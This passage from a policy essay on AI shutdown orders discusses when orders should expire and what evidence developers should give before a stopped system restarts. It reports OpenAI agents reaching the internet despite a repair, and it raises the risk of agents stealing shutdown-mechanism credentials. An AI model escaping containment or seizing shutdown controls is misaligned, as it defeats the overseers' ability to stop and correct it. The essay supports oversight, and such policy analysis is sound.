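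Fear of review matters most in the first hours, when delay is most dangerous, while political misuse does more damage the longer a company stays offline. This is a good argument for orders that expire unless officials renew them with fuller evidence. Under the rules in the Ralls case, a CFIUS order could freeze a deal for at most 90 days before the President had to decide. The House draft sets no expiry date, but an AI shutdown order could expire after seven days.

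### Before the system restarts

The House draft does not say when a stopped system may restart. NC12 would have required an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat before a data centre resumed work. That is sensible after a real danger, but the clause made no exception for a shutdown caused by a false alarm, when only the alarm may need repair. After such a shutdown, the system should restart as soon as investigators have shown that the alarm was wrong and that the shutdown damaged nothing.

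After a shutdown for a real danger, the developer should have to prove before restarting that it has found the cause, that its fix works and that the shutdown mechanism is still sound. Casar notes that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on July 5. The company restarted its evaluations on July 7 after repairing a server, but the repair evidently did not close the agents' route to the internet, which they reached the next day.

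A developer can test a suspected cause by replaying the incident on an isolated copy of the system, which is one reason to preserve the weights. A model may behave differently each time, so a single clean replay, one without the dangerous behaviour, proves little. If the behaviour appeared in 5 percent of replays before the fix, the formula used for counting tests of a shutdown mechanism requires 59 clean replays in a row to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the fix has lowered that rate.

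Staff should test the shutdown mechanism again even if it worked, because agents may have stolen its credentials or staff may have bypassed a safeguard in their hurry. They should replace every credential the agents could have reached, then shut down the repaired system once as a test before customers return.

An outside check makes the developer's evidence more convincing. Before Fable 5 returned, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in SecurityBrief US. Testing both could show what the change had achieved. Anthropic's figure for blocking the reported technique is more than 99 percent, but repeated attempts could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The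 company would therefore also need a way to detect repeated attempts.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI to keep its models paused until independent oversight exists. OpenAI can hire outside testers but cannot create a regulator, so under that condition a model could stay off indefinitely because Congress had not acted, even if OpenAI had fixed the fault.

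If nobody finds the cause of a fault, the developer might restart the system without the capability involved, or return to an earlier version that doesn't have the fault. The developer can also start with a small share of users, which limits the harm if something goes wrong. But if a fault affects one session in 100,000 and the developer starts with 10,000 sessions a day, the fault has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing on the first day. A first day without the fault is therefore weak evidence that access can safely be restored for everyone.
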